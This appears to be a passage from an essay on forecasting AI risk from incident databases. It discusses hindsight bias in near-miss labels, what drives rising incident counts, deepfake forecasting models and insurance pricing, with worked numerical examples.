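A recent use of the AI Incident Database has a similar weakness. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how Trustible, which sells AI governance software, matches past incidents to its customers' current uses of AI. A language model writes a short statement of what each failed system was for, as someone might have written it before deployment. But its source material mostly describes the failure. If the failure influences the wording, a test on old incidents would exaggerate how well the matches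 could have warned anyone. Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that these statements may misrepresent a system's purpose.

A fair test requires labels from dated files or from ratings that researchers locked at the time. The forecaster should also use a copy of the database from the date of the forecast, because later accidents influence which old incidents people add.

### Which label suits which forecast

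Someone estimating future risk should use the current understanding of the danger. If hundreds of utilities still use the same dosing controller as the water utility, it would be foolish to forecast from the 2024 estimate of 0.001 when the teardown raised it to 0.004. The forecaster also has to update the circumstances. In the invented figures, the escalation probability is 0.012 with a 2026 agent in the same session, and that is the relevant number for a utility that now uses the newer agent.

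Recognizability matters for forecasting how often people will get a warning. In the worked example with 60 incidents, coders with full files judged 27 to be dangerous as now understood, and coders with dated files had flagged 11 of those 27. If the future is like the past, people with similar information could recognize the danger in about 41 percent of dangerous events. When coders with full files tried to judge as of the earlier date, they flagged 18 incidents. If all 18 were among the 27, a forecaster using their answers would expect a warning in 67 percent of dangerous events. A government that relied on that figure might spend too much on responding to warnings and too little on protections that work without them.

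Even the lower figure is not a forecast of how often people will act in time. An analyst may recognize a danger and still fail to get the information to someone who can act on it, as in the Boeing 757 case.

### Other reasons for a rising count

Coding errors are only one reason that the number of near misses can change. Roughly,

flagged near misses = AI use × incidents per unit of use × share reported × share flagged.

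Suppose the number of incidents coded as near misses rises from 20 in 2024 to 120 in 2026. AI use may have doubled, the share of incidents that people report may have risen by half, and coders may have become twice as likely to label a reported incident a near miss. Together, these changes would produce the sixfold increase even if incidents were no more frequent per unit of use and no more dangerous. But the increase could also occur because AI agents cause six times as many incidents per task, and we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

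Recoding old incidents can isolate the change in coding. Changes in reporting are harder to measure, though the dates of new laws are known. In 1984, the NRC began to require detailed reports on every event involving a certain type of reactor shutdown, so it screened more events. New York's new reporting requirement for AI developers could similarly increase the number of known incidents even if the technology doesn't change. Tamuz warns that when reporting is voluntary, changes in the number of reports don't reliably indicate changes in safety.

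Capability is the hardest factor to separate because it affects several terms at once. A more capable AI agent may make fewer careless mistakes but do more damage when it makes one, and people will probably give it more work. Rerunning old incidents with a newer model can show whether it behaves more dangerously in the same situation, but not how often it will face that situation.

Richards and colleagues downloaded 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database in March 2025, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 about a year later. This increase of roughly half is hard to interpret because it includes any old events people added in the meantime.

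According to that framework, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because AI harm is so underreported. This is plausible for harm but a much less safe assumption for near misses of catastrophe. In the earlier example, coders flagged 27 incidents in a database that contained 10 dangerous ones. If the database had captured a quarter of all dangerous events, the true total would be 40, and 27 would be a valid lower bound. But if it had captured half, the total would be 20, and 27 would be too high.

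### Forecasts made so far

Several groups have tried to forecast AI incidents, though Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that most analysis of AI incidents still focused on causes and general patterns. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used the OECD monitor's data from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count in that data peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper projected that incidents could exceed 2,500 a month by 2030 if AI adoption went unchecked, or fall below current levels under strong regulation. Because these outcomes differ so much, the projections are more useful as scenarios than as a forecast.

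*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) made a narrower forecast of deepfake incidents over 12 months. It first estimated how many recent incidents were still missing from the data, then fitted three statistical models to the adjusted counts.

| Model | Forecast per month | 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a standard time-series model | 8.8 | 5–12 | Levels off at a high rate |
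| Prophet, which extends the trend | 16.4 | 12–21 | Continues to rise |
| Gaussian process regression | 2.6 | 0–6 | Has passed its peak |

The average was 9.3 a month, but the highest forecast is more than six times the lowest, and their intervals don't overlap. The choice of model therefore adds far more uncertainty than any single interval reflects. The study used data adjusted for media attention to detect changes in risk, but not for these forecasts, because they needed actual counts. An increase in news coverage could therefore still be mistaken for an increase in deepfakes.

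Both studies forecast the number of incidents, not the chance that one will become a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others (2025) that comes closer to the precursor sum. It multiplies the frequency of initiating events by the probability that the later steps succeed and by the size of the harm. Historical data provide the baseline, and experts estimate how much AI changes each figure. Barrett and others applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across different types of attack, sometimes by making attackers more capable and sometimes by letting them attack more often. Because the method estimates each step separately, it doesn't depend on near-miss labels, but experts who know about a recent attack may still overestimate how likely the steps that led to it were.

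Wei and Heim cite Kvist, Dattani and Wang (2025) on using incident information to estimate risks for insurance policies. Coding errors would directly affect the price of those policies. If a catastrophe would cost the insurer $1 billion, it would estimate an expected loss of $270 million from the 27 uncorrected flags, compared with $100 million if it counted only the 10 events that were really dangerous.
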